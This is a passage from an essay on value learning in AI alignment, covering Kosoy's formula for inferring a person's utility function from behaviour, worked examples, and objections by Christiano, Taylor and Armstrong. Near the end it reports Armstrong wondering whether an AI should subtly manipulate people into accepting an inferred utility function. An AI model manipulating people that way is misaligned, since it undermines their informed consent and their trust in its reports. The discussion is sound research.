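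The principle also doesn't specify what people are doing their best to achieve. Evolution shaped the brain's shortcuts, and Christiano thinks that if anyone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it would most likely be something like reproductive success. A program with a single clause about limited computation might therefore explain Clara's behaviour very well, yet infer that her goal is reproductive success.

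## Scoring each candidate set of values by how well the person pursues it

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician by training who works on AI alignment theory, has proposed a way to infer values that needs no list of biases. For each candidate utility function, it measures how well the person's behaviour serves that function and subtracts a penalty for complexity. The candidate with the highest score is the best guess at what the person values. This is probably the most explicit short specification anyone has offered, and it is precise enough to test with arithmetic.

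In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and machines, partly because she might use it to formalise value learning. If a program could recognise any agent and calculate its goal, programmers might not need a separate theory of human psychology.

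### The formula

The central definition comes from Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which develops a theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the physical universe. It measures an agent's intelligence relative to a goal by comparing the agent with random behaviour. Let G be the agent, which for a person is roughly the program their brain runs, and let G* be the policy it actually follows. In terms of a utility function U,

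g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

where π is a random policy. If half of all random policies do at least as well by U as the agent does, g is 1. If only one in 1024 does, g is 10. Kosoy and Appel write the definition with losses in place of utilities, which makes no difference to the result. They also allow the goal to refer to the agent, so that "maximise my own happiness" and "maximise Alice's happiness" are different goals for everyone except Alice.

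A high g is not enough to identify a goal, because everything is perfect at something. An online summary of a talk by Kosoy gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. A utility function that rewards this has to contain a complete description of the table, so the remedy is to subtract the function's Kolmogorov complexity:

score = g(G|U) − K(U)

The corresponding probability that the agent has the utility function U is

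Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

The score is the base-2 logarithm of the right-hand side, so each extra point doubles the probability of U. The summary's text describes the denominator as the probability that a random policy does worse than the agent, which would give less competent agents higher scores. Its formula instead uses the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent, as does Kosoy and Appel's definition.

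Subtracting K(U), rather than some other penalty, has a good statistical justification. A program that tries enough utility functions will find one that fits random behaviour by luck. For a single function U, the chance that a random policy reaches a score of s or more is at most 2^−(K(U) + s). The sum of 2^−K(U) over all utility functions is at most 1, provided each function's program marks its own end. So the chance that a random policy reaches a score of s or more on any utility function is at most 2^−s. A score of 10 is therefore good evidence that the behaviour isn't random, even after a search through every utility function.

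### Twenty sweets

A constructed example shows how the score behaves. Someone chooses between a red and a blue sweet 20 times and takes red 18 times, with lapses on the 4th and 13th choices. Suppose that all 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of choices are equally likely under the random policy, and that "wants red" takes 5 bits to describe. A sequence does at least as well as this person if it contains 18, 19 or 20 reds, and there are

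190 + 20 + 1 = 211

of these. So g = −log₂(211 / 1,048,576) = 12.3, and the score is 12.3 − 5 = 7.3.

"Wants blue" also takes 5 bits, but the person took blue only twice. All but 21 of the sequences do at least that well, so g is almost exactly 0 and the score is about −5. The formula therefore makes "wants red" roughly 5000 times as probable as "wants blue". This improves on favouring simplicity alone, which doesn't distinguish a set of values from its negation. The hypothesis that the person has no preference also fits poorly, because every policy serves the zero utility function equally well and g is exactly 0.

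Other candidates treat the lapses as part of what the person wants. "Wants red, except on the 4th and 13th choices" fits perfectly, and only one sequence in the whole set does as well, so g = 20. There are 190 ways to choose two occasions out of 20, so stating which two takes log₂ 190 = 7.6 bits. The total complexity is then 12.6 bits and the score is 7.4, slightly higher than for "wants red". The scores are close because 190 of the 211 sequences in the first calculation have exactly two lapses, which makes the increase in g almost equal to the increase in complexity. The longer description also needs some extra bits to state that there are two exceptions, which would probably bring its score below that of "wants red".

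A pattern in the lapses would break the tie in favour of the wrong candidate. Suppose the lapses fall on the 10th and 20th choices, perhaps because the person's attention fails on every tenth choice, and that adding "except every tenth time" takes 4 more bits. The table gives the scores in both cases, assuming that "wants nothing" takes 1 bit.

| Candidate | Bits to describe | Score, lapses on 4th and 13th | Score, lapses on 10th and 20th |
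|---|---|---|---|
| wants red | 5 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| wants blue | 5 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| wants nothing | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| wants red except on the two occasions listed | 12.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| wants red except every tenth time | 9 | −1.6 | 11.0 |

When the lapses are regular, the last candidate scores highest, and the formula makes it about 13 times as probable as "wants red". The formula therefore treats lapses of attention as a desire for blue sweets on every tenth occasion.

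Clara's diet gives a more extreme result. Suppose she eats ten meals at home and ten at work, always has cake at home and always has salad at work. Half of her meals are salads, and about 59% of random sequences contain at least that many, so g for "wants salad" is 0.8. If that value takes 5 bits to describe, its score is 0.8 − 5 = −4.2. If "wants cake at home and salad at work" takes 9 bits, its score is 20 − 9 = 11, which makes it nearly 40,000 times as probable as "wants salad". An AI that relied on this score would keep her diet as it is.

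A bias that keeps recurring will eventually be worth including in the function. One sympathetic online explanation of Kosoy's work suggests instead that a preference for simple functions will tend to pick out people's real values, because a function that also included their biases would be more complex. Describing a bias does take extra bits, but the function has to include the description only once, while every lapse it accounts for raises g.

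The penalty also affects values that people haven't acted on. If the record contains only actual choices, a preference that never affected any of them adds nothing to g but still adds to K(U), so the best-scoring function will leave it out. Few people have ever had to choose between a conscious friend and an unconscious imitation, so the best-scoring function could leave out consciousness, as the flawed specification in Yudkowsky's example does.

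### A familiar model of error

When policies are equally likely, the formula contains its own β, the number that measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. In that case, it only appears to avoid the problem of choosing β.

Take a record of N choices between two options, where the utility of the whole record is the sum of the utilities of the choices. When N is large,

g ≈ N + log₂(probability of the record under the exponential choice rule)

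where β takes whatever value fits the record best, as long as it isn't negative. For the person with the sweets, the best-fitting rule gives red a probability of 0.9. The record then has probability 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, whose base-2 logarithm is −9.4, and the approximation gives g ≈ 10.6. The exact figure was 12.3, but the error grows so much more slowly than N that it hardly matters for a long record.

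In this version, the score amounts to fitting the exponential choice rule with the same β for every choice and adding a preference for simple utility functions. The programmer doesn't have to pick β, but the score will still misjudge someone whose reliability varies, like the half-asleep tea drinker.

### "Acts exactly as this brain does"

A commenter on the online summary raised an objection that is an extreme case of the tenth-sweet pattern. If all policies are equally likely, and the number of actions exceeds the number of bits needed to specify the commenter's brain, the formula seems to assign the commenter a utility function that is 1 for acting exactly as that brain would and 0 for anything else. An AI that pursued this function would try to keep the commenter behaving exactly as before, mistakes included.

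The objection is correct, and we can calculate when it takes effect. Consider someone who makes N choices and takes red 90% of the time. The number of sequences with at least that many reds is about 2^(0.47N), where

0.47 = −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9

The two scores are therefore

score for "wants red" ≈ N − 0.47N − K(red) = 0.53N − K(red)

score for "acts exactly as this brain does" ≈ N − K(brain)

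and the second is larger once

0.47N > K(brain) − K(red)

The left-hand side grows with every choice in the record, while the right-hand side, the number of extra bits it takes to describe the brain, stays the same.

This works only because the brain's structure predicts the lapses. If they were truly random, the program would have to list them, which would add about 0.47 bits per choice and cancel the gain, as it did with the irregular lapses in the example. Real lapses have causes, which a full enough description of the brain includes.

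Kosoy and Appel define a policy as a response to every possible history, so N counts the choices a person would have made in situations that never arose as well as the ones they actually made. Suppose a brain takes 10^15 bits to describe, or about ten bits for each of a hundred trillion connections. Exact imitation would then win after about 2.1 × 10^15 choices. Someone would have to make over 800,000 choices a second for eighty years to reach that number. But a person who receives just fifty yes-or-no observations, one after another, has about 2.25 × 10^15 possible histories, counting the partial ones, which would be enough for exact imitation to win.

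Shorter descriptions of error improve the score after far fewer choices. At a 10% error rate, a clause that predicts every lapse and takes 40 bits to write saves more bits than it adds within a hundred choices. The best-scoring candidate would therefore include the person's most regular habits, added one by one, long before it became an exact copy of the brain.

### Weighting policies by simplicity

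The natural repair is to stop treating all policies as equally likely. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* leaves the distribution of random policies open but suggests a simplicity prior, which gives a policy π a weight of about 2^−K(π). The person's own policy then has a weight of about 2^−K(G*), so g can't be much more than K(G*) on any utility function. A utility function that rewards exact imitation of the person also has a complexity of about K(G*). Subtracting this from g leaves a score close to zero, however many choices the person makes.

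Unfortunately, the same repair also limits the score of every other candidate. Take any utility function U, and consider a program that tries every possible policy, calculates how well each one does by U, and keeps the best. The program consists of a description of U and some fixed instructions for the search, which take c bits. The best policy for U therefore has a complexity of at most K(U) + c, and no agent can do better by U than this policy does. It follows that

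Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)] ≥ 2^−(K(U) + c)

g(G|U) ≤ K(U) + c

score = g(G|U) − K(U) ≤ c

So even a flawless agent can't score more than c.

In the sweets example, suppose a policy takes 3 more bits to describe than the value it serves. "Wants red" is a 5-bit value, and "always take red" is an 8-bit policy. The policy satisfies "wants red" better than the person does, so g for that value is at most 8 and its score is at most 3. These limits hold even if the person chooses 20 million sweets. "Take red except every tenth time" is a 12-bit policy that serves a 9-bit value, and that value also scores 3. Exact imitation of the brain scores about 3 as well.

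The repaired score no longer rewards the program for treating a habit as a value, but it doesn't penalise this either. It still rules out "wants blue", which scores about −5 as before. But the choice among the readings that matter most depends on a few bits of overhead, which vary with the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions about simplicity led to much the same deadlock.

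The derivation assumes that there are finitely many policies and that a program can calculate how well each would do. The calculation requires beliefs about the consequences of actions. The limit on g rises by the number of bits needed to describe those beliefs, but it still doesn't depend on how skilful the agent is.

Kosoy knew about this difficulty. In an earlier attempt to define goal-directed behaviour, she observed that one can always describe a policy as the best one for a certain utility function and a certain set of beliefs. This description is only slightly longer than the descriptions of the function and the beliefs combined. So a definition based on description length alone cannot require a policy to be much more complex than the goal it serves.

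### Charging for computation

Her solution was to replace K with a measure C that counts computation as well as program length. C combines five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory needed to prepare the policy, and the time and memory needed to run it. Preparing a policy corresponds roughly to training a machine learning system. C includes the logarithms of the running times, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits down.

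A policy is then intelligent to degree s, relative to a utility function U and a set of beliefs, if every policy π that does at least as well satisfies

C(π) ≥ C(U) + (cost of the beliefs) + s

This s already includes the penalty for a complex goal, so it corresponds to the later score and not to g.

The change helps because the score can now rise with skill, as chess shows. The rules and the goal of winning are short, and so is a program that examines every possible game. But Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 such games, and the logarithm of that number is about 400 bits. A player who never made a mistake could therefore score up to about 400 on the goal of winning. A grandmaster would score much less, because a far smaller search is enough to beat a grandmaster.

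In the discussion of this definition, a commenter raised the greedy reading again, objecting that anyone can turn a policy into a reward function that rewards only following that policy, and that this adds very little to the description's length. Kosoy replied that such a function takes about as long to describe as the policy itself, so the policy's intelligence relative to it is close to zero. Under her definition, a goal counts only if its description is much shorter than that of the behaviour it explains.

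She later noticed that the definition can work without a penalty for computation, provided that the beliefs are impossible to compute. The standard example is the Solomonoff prior, which considers every computable hypothesis about the world and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can calculate it exactly, so none can carry out the exhaustive search exactly. Kosoy and Appel similarly expect that extending their theory to an unlimited time horizon will let them prove that there are agents with arbitrarily high g.

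This second solution probably doesn't help with human values, because people fall far short of the best possible policy for almost anything they want. A short program that ran an approximate search for 10^100 steps would presumably do better than any person, so the old limit would apply to people even if it didn't apply to perfect agents. To give ordinary people high scores, the formula has to penalize computing time.

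This penalty also changes which behaviour counts as evidence. Kosoy writes that a policy has to do some "hard work" for its goal before it makes sense to attribute the goal to it. Ordering a salad isn't hard, since "always order salad" is a very simple policy, so Clara's lunches would reveal almost nothing about her values. A year spent working out how to train for a marathon around a full-time job and a bad knee would be much better evidence that she cares about her health.

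People also work hard for things they would rather not want. A smoker who always knows which shops are open late, and who arranges long journeys around places to smoke, is pursuing cigarettes skilfully. This skill would raise the score of sets of values that include smoking, even if the smoker wishes they could quit.

### How much ambiguity would remain

Kosoy doesn't assume that humans are perfect agents. She suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is "somewhat ambiguous", but thinks it's probably safe to settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, or by some method that avoids large risks. This is reasonable if all the top candidates would lead an AI to do nearly the same thing. But in Clara's case, one top candidate would lead the AI to help her eat salad at home, and another would lead it to bring her cake.

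Kosoy has conjectured that if a policy counts as highly intelligent relative to two different pairs of utility function and beliefs, then the best policy for either pair is also nearly the best for the other. If this is true, it wouldn't matter much which pair the AI chose. She presented the conjecture in opposition to Armstrong's thesis that preferences can't be deduced from behaviour alone.

A commenter answered that two different utility functions could have the same best policy, so even if the conjecture is true, behaviour doesn't determine the utility function. Kosoy replied that an AI doesn't need to recover the function, only to act in a way that serves it. She hoped for theorems about an AI that observes the best possible policy for a certain amount of computation and works out what would be best with more. This fits Ben well, who would presumably check the label if it took no effort.

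The reply is good, but Kosoy thinks her formal statement of the conjecture is false, though another version might be true. The conjecture would also apply only to agents above some level of intelligence, and nobody has shown that people reach that level with respect to their most important values. Clara, for example, might not. The two readings of her diet differ because she isn't pursuing her health very effectively.

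Kosoy also points out that her later measure uses more than outward behaviour. The agent can have access to a computer, which she calls the envelope, and the measure counts the agent's exchanges with this computer as part of the policy. She writes that the policy then, in a sense, reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts". If this approach works for humans, an evening Clara spends planning healthy meals could count as evidence even if she eats cake afterwards. But someone has to specify which processes belong to the agent and which to the computer. Kosoy suggests that the formula may need a further penalty for complex ways of dividing the two.

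### How short the program would be

The formula for the score fits on one line, but each symbol in it depends on a definition elsewhere. A program that computes the score would need to define a policy, a prior over policies, and beliefs about what would happen under each policy. It would also need to find G, the program that the person's brain runs. Kosoy and Appel's construction for this, the bridge transform, takes a hypothesis about the universe and works out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

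All of this could still be short compared with a list of human values or biases. According to the online summary, programmers could give the definitions to an AI as they stand and leave it to find ways of estimating the quantities. The formula might therefore be compact in both senses, but nobody could run it exactly, because no general procedure computes K. Its safety would depend on how the AI's approximations behaved.

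The method seems to need a manageable amount of evidence. In the version with equally likely policies, each choice between two options adds about 0.53 bits to g if the person errs 10% of the time. A utility function of 1000 bytes, the length Yudkowsky used as an illustration, would need about 15,000 such choices before its score rose above zero. Most people probably make that many within a few years, though few of them would bear on their deepest values.

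### Outcomes worse than nothing

The original theory also restricted what a person could value. Roughly, the person had to consider it better for the universe to run more computations. Kosoy calls this the monotonicity principle and admits it is odd. If it holds, no outcome can be worse than the end of the universe, and for a selfish agent nothing is worse than death.

She illustrates the principle with an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be the worst case, and having both must be the best. The theory therefore can't describe someone who hates the red room so much that they would rather experience nothing. A reader asked how the theory could model humans, who easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know," and then listed some possibilities.

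About a year after the article appeared, she still considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew meant accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) has since proposed new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it calls the theory's biggest limitation. If the new definitions work, the formula can consider a much more human range of utility functions, but they won't help it separate values from habits.

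Kosoy built the measure into Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), her plan for an AI that finds out who caused it to exist, infers their utility function and pursues it. She wrote in her outline of the plan that inferring the utility function needed a lot more research before anyone could fully specify that step. She now hopes to build on an approach called computational superimitation, or a successor to it, but only once the theory is much more advanced and researchers have tested its assumptions extensively.

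### Better than chance

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any formula that picks out one utility function from behaviour must contain an assumption about how people pursue what they value. The denominator here introduces the normative assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they value, because a candidate gains credit only to the extent that the person serves it better than random policies do.

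A contributor to the discussion of *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* writes that intelligence is the ability to find ways to achieve goals, wherever the goals come from. Kosoy reverses this by looking for the simple goals that a person seems most intelligent at pursuing. Assuming that people are competent at pursuing their goals is much weaker than assuming they act optimally, and it is true of most people most of the time, as when someone who wants tea usually manages to get it.

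However, the assumption has to hold for each part of a person's values separately, because it takes very few bits to reverse the sign of one part and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a dieter wants to lose weight, but their strict days lead to such large binges that they end up heavier than if they had chosen every meal at random. The formula would score "wants to gain weight" higher than "wants to lose weight", which is backwards. The dieter's distress wouldn't change the result unless the program also included a rule for treating distress as evidence.

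The assumption also depends on which distribution of random policies someone chooses to represent chance. With equally likely policies, "wants salad" and "wants cake" both score −4.2 for Clara, since she eats ten of each. If the random policy instead picked salad for only one meal in ten, as a random choice from a bakery's menu might, ten salads in 20 meals would be very unlikely by chance. The score for "wants salad" would rise to 12.1, while "wants cake" would fall to −5. If the random policy picked salad for nine meals in ten, the two scores would be swapped. Clara's meals are the same in all three cases, and they don't show which random policy is the right comparison.

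## Whether people have definite values for a program to find

Kosoy's score can find a person's values only if a single utility function can describe them, and Christiano doubts that any can. The two argued about this in an online discussion before Kosoy published the score, and their disagreement turned out to be narrower than it first seemed. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, was the first in that discussion to object that nobody could tell if a program had extracted the wrong values.

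### The argument from alien values

Kosoy's physicalist proposal would infer values from a description of the world. Taylor objected that the necessary work on human imperfections looked more like psychology than decision theory. Kosoy answered that programmers could delegate the psychology to the AI if they could specify what would count as success in that research and write those criteria into the AI's goal.

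To argue that such criteria exist, she imagined an alien species called the Zerg, who are intelligent and fully cooperative but have their own values and their own biases. Her argument has four steps:

1. Thousands of brilliant people, working for many generations, would probably come to understand Zerg values well enough.
2. If they went on to do the same for a second and a third species, their work would resemble the discovery of physical laws.
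3. Mathematics can specify how to discover physical laws. Solomonoff induction, which updates the Solomonoff prior on evidence, is such a specification.
4. So mathematics can probably also specify how to discover the values of an unknown agent.

Kosoy defends the first step by arguing that if outsiders could never understand Zerg values, even in principle, then presumably nobody could understand another human's values either, which she finds hard to believe. This defence is convincing but limited. The scientists would succeed partly because they already had a sense of what a mistake looks like and a habit of believing cooperative people about their own wishes. They could use such assumptions for generations without being able to write them down.

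The fourth step is weaker, because Solomonoff induction scores hypotheses by how well they predict. If two accounts of Zerg values predict the same behaviour, the method can only favour the simpler one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions show how little that helps. A formal method for discovering values would need another standard. Christiano made a related point when he called the comparison strange. He and Kosoy had already assumed that the AI could make powerful inferences, and he wanted to know what problem it should apply them to.

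Kosoy replied that she had meant the analogy more loosely. People once had only a vague, intuitive idea of how to infer laws from observations, and Solomonoff induction made it rigorous. She expects the same to happen to the idea of human values. This gives some reason for optimism, but it is only one precedent. Her later score is best seen as an attempt to supply the missing standard.

She didn't expect the answer to be exact. Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of programming language, but in her view all choices that aren't contrived give similar results. She expected the same of value extraction, and thought every natural version of the procedure would return a utility function good enough for an excellent future. Clara's meals give some reason to doubt this, since Kosoy's own score gave opposite results about cake and salad under two fairly natural choices of random policy.

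### What Christiano denied

Christiano said that the aliens were beside the point. Even when he looked at himself, he didn't think that his behaviour was well represented by any map from states of the world to how much he liked them. He gave some simple models of people who are not imperfectly maximising fixed preferences:

- A person may consist of interacting processes that want different things.
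- Their preferences may change over time.
- What they prefer may depend on which options are available, as when someone picks the medium coffee only if the shop also sells a large one.
- They may have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and how they resolve the conflict may depend on the order in which they think about it.

He expected real people to be messier than any of these.

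Kosoy thought a utility function only had to be a good guide to what people should do, not a good description of their behaviour. Psychologists call departures from utility maximisation biases, and people who notice a bias in themselves usually conclude that they did something stupid rather than that they don't know what they want. She also asked what could make a choice wrong if the person had no real values that they were imperfectly pursuing.

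A choice can be wrong even when there is no single utility function to judge it by. If a person is several processes with different aims, a choice that leaves every process worse off is a mistake by any standard. Such a person has definite values about some things but not others.

Kosoy also argued that if behaviour doesn't reveal values, they must exist somewhere outside the physical universe. That doesn't follow, because values could be physical features of the brain that behaviour doesn't reveal, as with Alice, the poker player whose code shows whether she is trying to win. They could also depend partly on a normative assumption, as Armstrong believes.

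Christiano then conceded that there are utility functions people would be happy to see an AI maximise, and that observing human behaviour is the way to construct one. He objected only to getting the function directly, by looking for the one that best explains the behaviour.

### Errors that never come to light

Taylor's objection applies even if people have definite values. Programmers would get no feedback if their program extracted the wrong ones, so they would more or less have to solve cognitive science, decision theory and the choice of a prior at the first attempt. She preferred to build an AI on short-term predictions of behaviour because researchers can check them. The AI could, for instance, imitate people or take actions they would approve of. A method for using these predictions could still have flaws, but she thought a reliable one would be much easier to design.

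Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard. One of her suggestions was to have an extremely capable mathematical program compare formally described scenarios, so that people could check whether the extracted utility function ranked them sensibly. She admitted that this would work only for simple scenarios and that the function could easily give perverse results elsewhere. But she thought a few successful tests would count for much more if people already had principled reasons to trust the function.

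This is a sensible view of evidence, and physicists rely on something like it when they extend a well-tested theory to places they can't visit. But physicists trust their principles because they have survived many tests that could have refuted them. We would have to trust the principles behind a value extractor mainly on the basis of argument. Later in the discussion, Christiano said that Kosoy's approach should be at best a plan B, for use if nothing with more direct feedback worked.

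Taylor also raised the possibility of a more conservative program, which would assume only that human error fits some model in a given class and would guarantee a reasonable result under every model in that class. An AI that considered every positive β could safely serve tea to the tea drinker. If the class also included a negative β, no drink would be safe. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of which models to leave out, and that choice is a normative assumption.

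### A committee of two

Christiano supported his argument with the example of a program that studies a committee instead of a person. The right answer to what the committee wants seems to be the result of some bargain among its members, and he didn't see how the program would find this by searching for the preferences the committee satisfies most effectively.

Some invented numbers show where each side is right. A committee has two members and four options. If a program gives weight w to the first member and 1 − w to the second, it values the options as follows:

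| Option | Value to first member | Value to second member | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3w |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3w |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose they choose C. C maximises the weighted total if 3w and 3 − 3w are both at most 2, so any w from 1/3 to 2/3 explains the choice.

Kosoy's reply to Christiano contains the general version of this result. A choice is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. If a committee chooses efficiently and can mix its options by lottery, then some weighted sum of its members' utilities explains its choices. She suggested picking a function somewhere in the middle of the range, which here means w = 1/2. More complex choices usually narrow the range. For instance, if the members still chose C after someone added an option worth 2.8 to the first member and 1 to the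 second, w could be at most 5/9.

So the choice of C supports Kosoy, because the program finds a reasonable compromise without a theory of committees, even though the committee has no mind of its own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that independently supports the weighted sum. Under this theorem, an AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utility functions if the AI and all the people satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, the people share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers.

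But the weighted sum may not preserve the bargain when an AI creates new options. Suppose the members chose C by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. Without an agreement they get D, which is worth 1 to each. C gives each of them a gain of 1, so its product is 1, while A and B each leave one member worse off than D. The AI now offers E, worth 10 to the first member and 1 to the second, and F, worth 4 to each. If the members have to pick one option outright, they will pick F, because its product is 3 × 3 = 9 and E's is 9 × 0 = 0. The AI's totals are 1 + 9w for E and 4 for F, so it will pick E for every w above 1/3. So under nearly every weight that explained the old compromise, the AI will pick an option that leaves the second member no better off than having no agreement. Kosoy noticed that Nash bargaining doesn't carry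 over to a larger set of options, and she wasn't sure whether this was a serious flaw.

If the members quarrel and end up with D, no w explains the outcome, since C beats D by 2 to 1 whatever the weights. This supports Christiano's claim that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise. A program that has to explain D must attribute something odd to the committee, such as a taste for deadlock. Under Kosoy's later score, a function that strongly favours one member would even rank higher than a balanced one, because D is the worst option under equal weights but beats A or B under very unequal ones. Christiano thought the only way to get from the committee's actual decisions to the bargain it ought to have made was to infer how its members would reflect, and then run that reflection.

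Kosoy answered that the right kind of inference would recover the result of long deliberation without anyone describing it. She treated irrationality as too little time to think combined with bad starting assumptions. In her example, a patient begins 90% confident that homeopathy works and then sees a controlled trial that favours conventional medicine. When rushed, the patient ignores the trial and takes the homeopathic pill. Given time to think, the patient realises that such trials are reliable and takes the conventional pill. Even if the patient is usually rushed, the program should infer a preference for whichever pill works, because this explains both kinds of choice.

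For the committee, this means that if the members settle on D in short meetings and C in long ones, the program should regard D as a lapse. This is a good reply when extra thought leads towards the better option, but it doesn't help if the members distrust each other more the longer they talk. Kosoy also acknowledged that a program which infers values and starting assumptions together might overfit by adjusting one or the other to explain every quirk in the behaviour. She expected the right formalism to strike a balance but had no full argument that it would.

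### Building a utility function out of fragments

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts from the view that there is no finished utility function to discover. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the method, and the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences. The method constructs a utility function from a person's partial preferences, each of which compares a few situations that differ in one respect. An example is "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged".

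People have few such preferences in mind at any moment, so the AI also has to consider how they would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long one could create the preference it was meant to uncover. Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it, and the method reduces the weight for situations far outside human experience. The synthesis then goes roughly like this:

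1. Group similar preferences and extend each group to cover all possible situations.
2. Put the groups on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.
3. Let preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", raise or lower the weights of those below them.
4. Let preferences about the synthesis, such as a philosopher's wish for simple principles, alter how the earlier steps work.

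Suppose that, when Clara is at home, her liking for cake has a weight of 3 and her concern for her health has a weight of 2, so the sum favours cake. She also wishes she cared less about cake. The sum favours salad if this wish halves the weight of cake to 1.5, but still favours cake if the wish reduces the weight by only a fifth, to 2.4. Clara supplies the wish and its strength, but the designer decides how much a wish of that strength should change the weights.

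Armstrong knows that the synthesis involves many such decisions, and he hopes that all reasonable ways of making them will avoid disaster, because the method includes very general preferences as well as narrow ones. If an AI proposed to abolish human contact because relationships can be painful, most people's other preferences would count heavily against it. This makes disaster less likely, but it doesn't guarantee anything about smaller matters such as Clara's dinner.

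Only the rules of synthesis are short in Armstrong's method. The person supplies all the content and much of the ranking, and the AI has to find the partial preferences, which means working out what activity in a brain refers to. Armstrong deliberately aimed for an adequate method rather than an elegant one, because he feared that searching for elegance might sacrifice genuine preferences. He avoids the theorem about behaviour by using the brain's internal models as evidence, and he openly adopts the normative assumption that certain features of those models count as preferences.

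The hardest part may be extending a partial preference to unfamiliar situations. One commenter wanted there to be positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. The commenter thought this was a very hard philosophical problem and couldn't see how standard machine learning would solve it. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it, and said the problem belonged to the step that connects mental symbols with the world. That seems right, but it doesn't make the program any easier to write.

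Some fragments are also inconsistent with each other. *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. After a full circuit, the starting city would have to be nicer than itself. No utility function can satisfy all these comparisons, so the synthesis has to override at least one. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the whole procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and reports that doing so suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

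Another commenter concluded that once someone has specified the method and the model of the human, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check itself against, and it can only model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong preferred to say that people lack consistent preferences and the AI looks for a good approximation. On either description, the program can't be correct in the way that a program for finding prime numbers can. People could at most judge that its result was good enough, and Armstrong worried that many would say "no" simply because a machine was telling them what they really want. He suggested involving people in the construction. He also wondered whether the AI should subtly manipulate people into accepting the result if it was clearly safe, but another reader thought this would only make them trust the AI less.

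### Asking what a person would conclude

Christiano's own proposal, indirect normativity, avoids having to interpret a person's behaviour. It defines the AI's goal as whatever a particular person would conclude after reflecting for a very long time in a specified setting. In the version he and Kosoy discussed, the setting is a simulated environment with a terminal, and the person eventually enters a formal description of the goal into the terminal.

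The AI doesn't need to run the simulation, which would take far too much computing power. It treats the person's conclusion as an unknown and acts on its best estimates. Suppose it considers an irreversible plan and thinks there is a 90% chance that the person would eventually value the plan at +1 and a 10% chance that they would value it at −100. The expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1

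so the AI should prefer to wait, even though the plan would probably turn out well.

The definition can be short if data such as a brain scan describes the person and a few pages describe the room. It needs no list of biases and no theory of how behaviour relates to values. The person does all the ethical reasoning, and the AI has to predict the outcome. Christiano emphasised that he needed only to be able to predict what would happen as people reflected, without knowing how they are structured. A person made up of conflicting processes could use the time in the room to work out a compromise between them.

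The main objection to idealised reflection is that its conclusion might depend on the setting. Armstrong lists it among the methods that can go wrong, because someone who thinks for a very long time may drift away from their original values or reach a stable view more or less at random. If reflection has even a 1 in 1000 chance of going irreversibly wrong each year, a person has about a 90% chance of reflecting safely for a century, but only a 37% chance of doing so for a millennium.

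One reply is that the person can spend the early years making the later ones safer, for example by keeping records and arranging for others to check their reasoning. This should reduce accidents, but it wouldn't ensure that different sensible ways of thinking lead to the same conclusions. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked Kosoy what her method would do if the Zerg believed that their values depended on unsolved philosophical problems. Kosoy answered with an example in which the Zerg hold "rubes" sacred and abhor "bleggs". They all agree that red cubes are rubes and blue eggs are bleggs, but they disagree about blue cubes. She said that if the Zerg would decide after enough thought that blue cubes are rubes, the AI should treat blue cubes as good.

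This works if all careful thought leads to that conclusion. But Zerg who began with questions of shape might come to revere blue cubes, while Zerg who began with colour might come to hate them. Then there would be no fact about what "enough thought" leads to until someone chose the order of topics, and that choice would count towards the program's length.

Kosoy said that, of the options Wei Dai had listed, her approach was closest to simulating some Zerg until they solved the problems, which made it similar to Christiano's. Her main objection to Christiano's approach was that, to the AI, the simulation is an arbitrary program with no known structure to exploit, so it may be infeasible to build an AI that pursues its output. Christiano agreed that no known technique could implement such a goal, but he thought Kosoy's utility function would also be far too complex to compute for real people.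 He persuaded her that an AI might not need a theory of physical agents, but she soon added that she had found a strong argument that it did.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also relies on reflection, but applies it to humanity as a whole and gives weight to wishes that people's improved selves would agree on. It leaves open how to improve them and how much agreement is enough. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls coherent extrapolated volition the long-standing proposal for what "human values" means, and suggests replacing it with an account of the desires that evolution gave people. Like the argument from the genome, such an account would still need a principle for separating values from biases.

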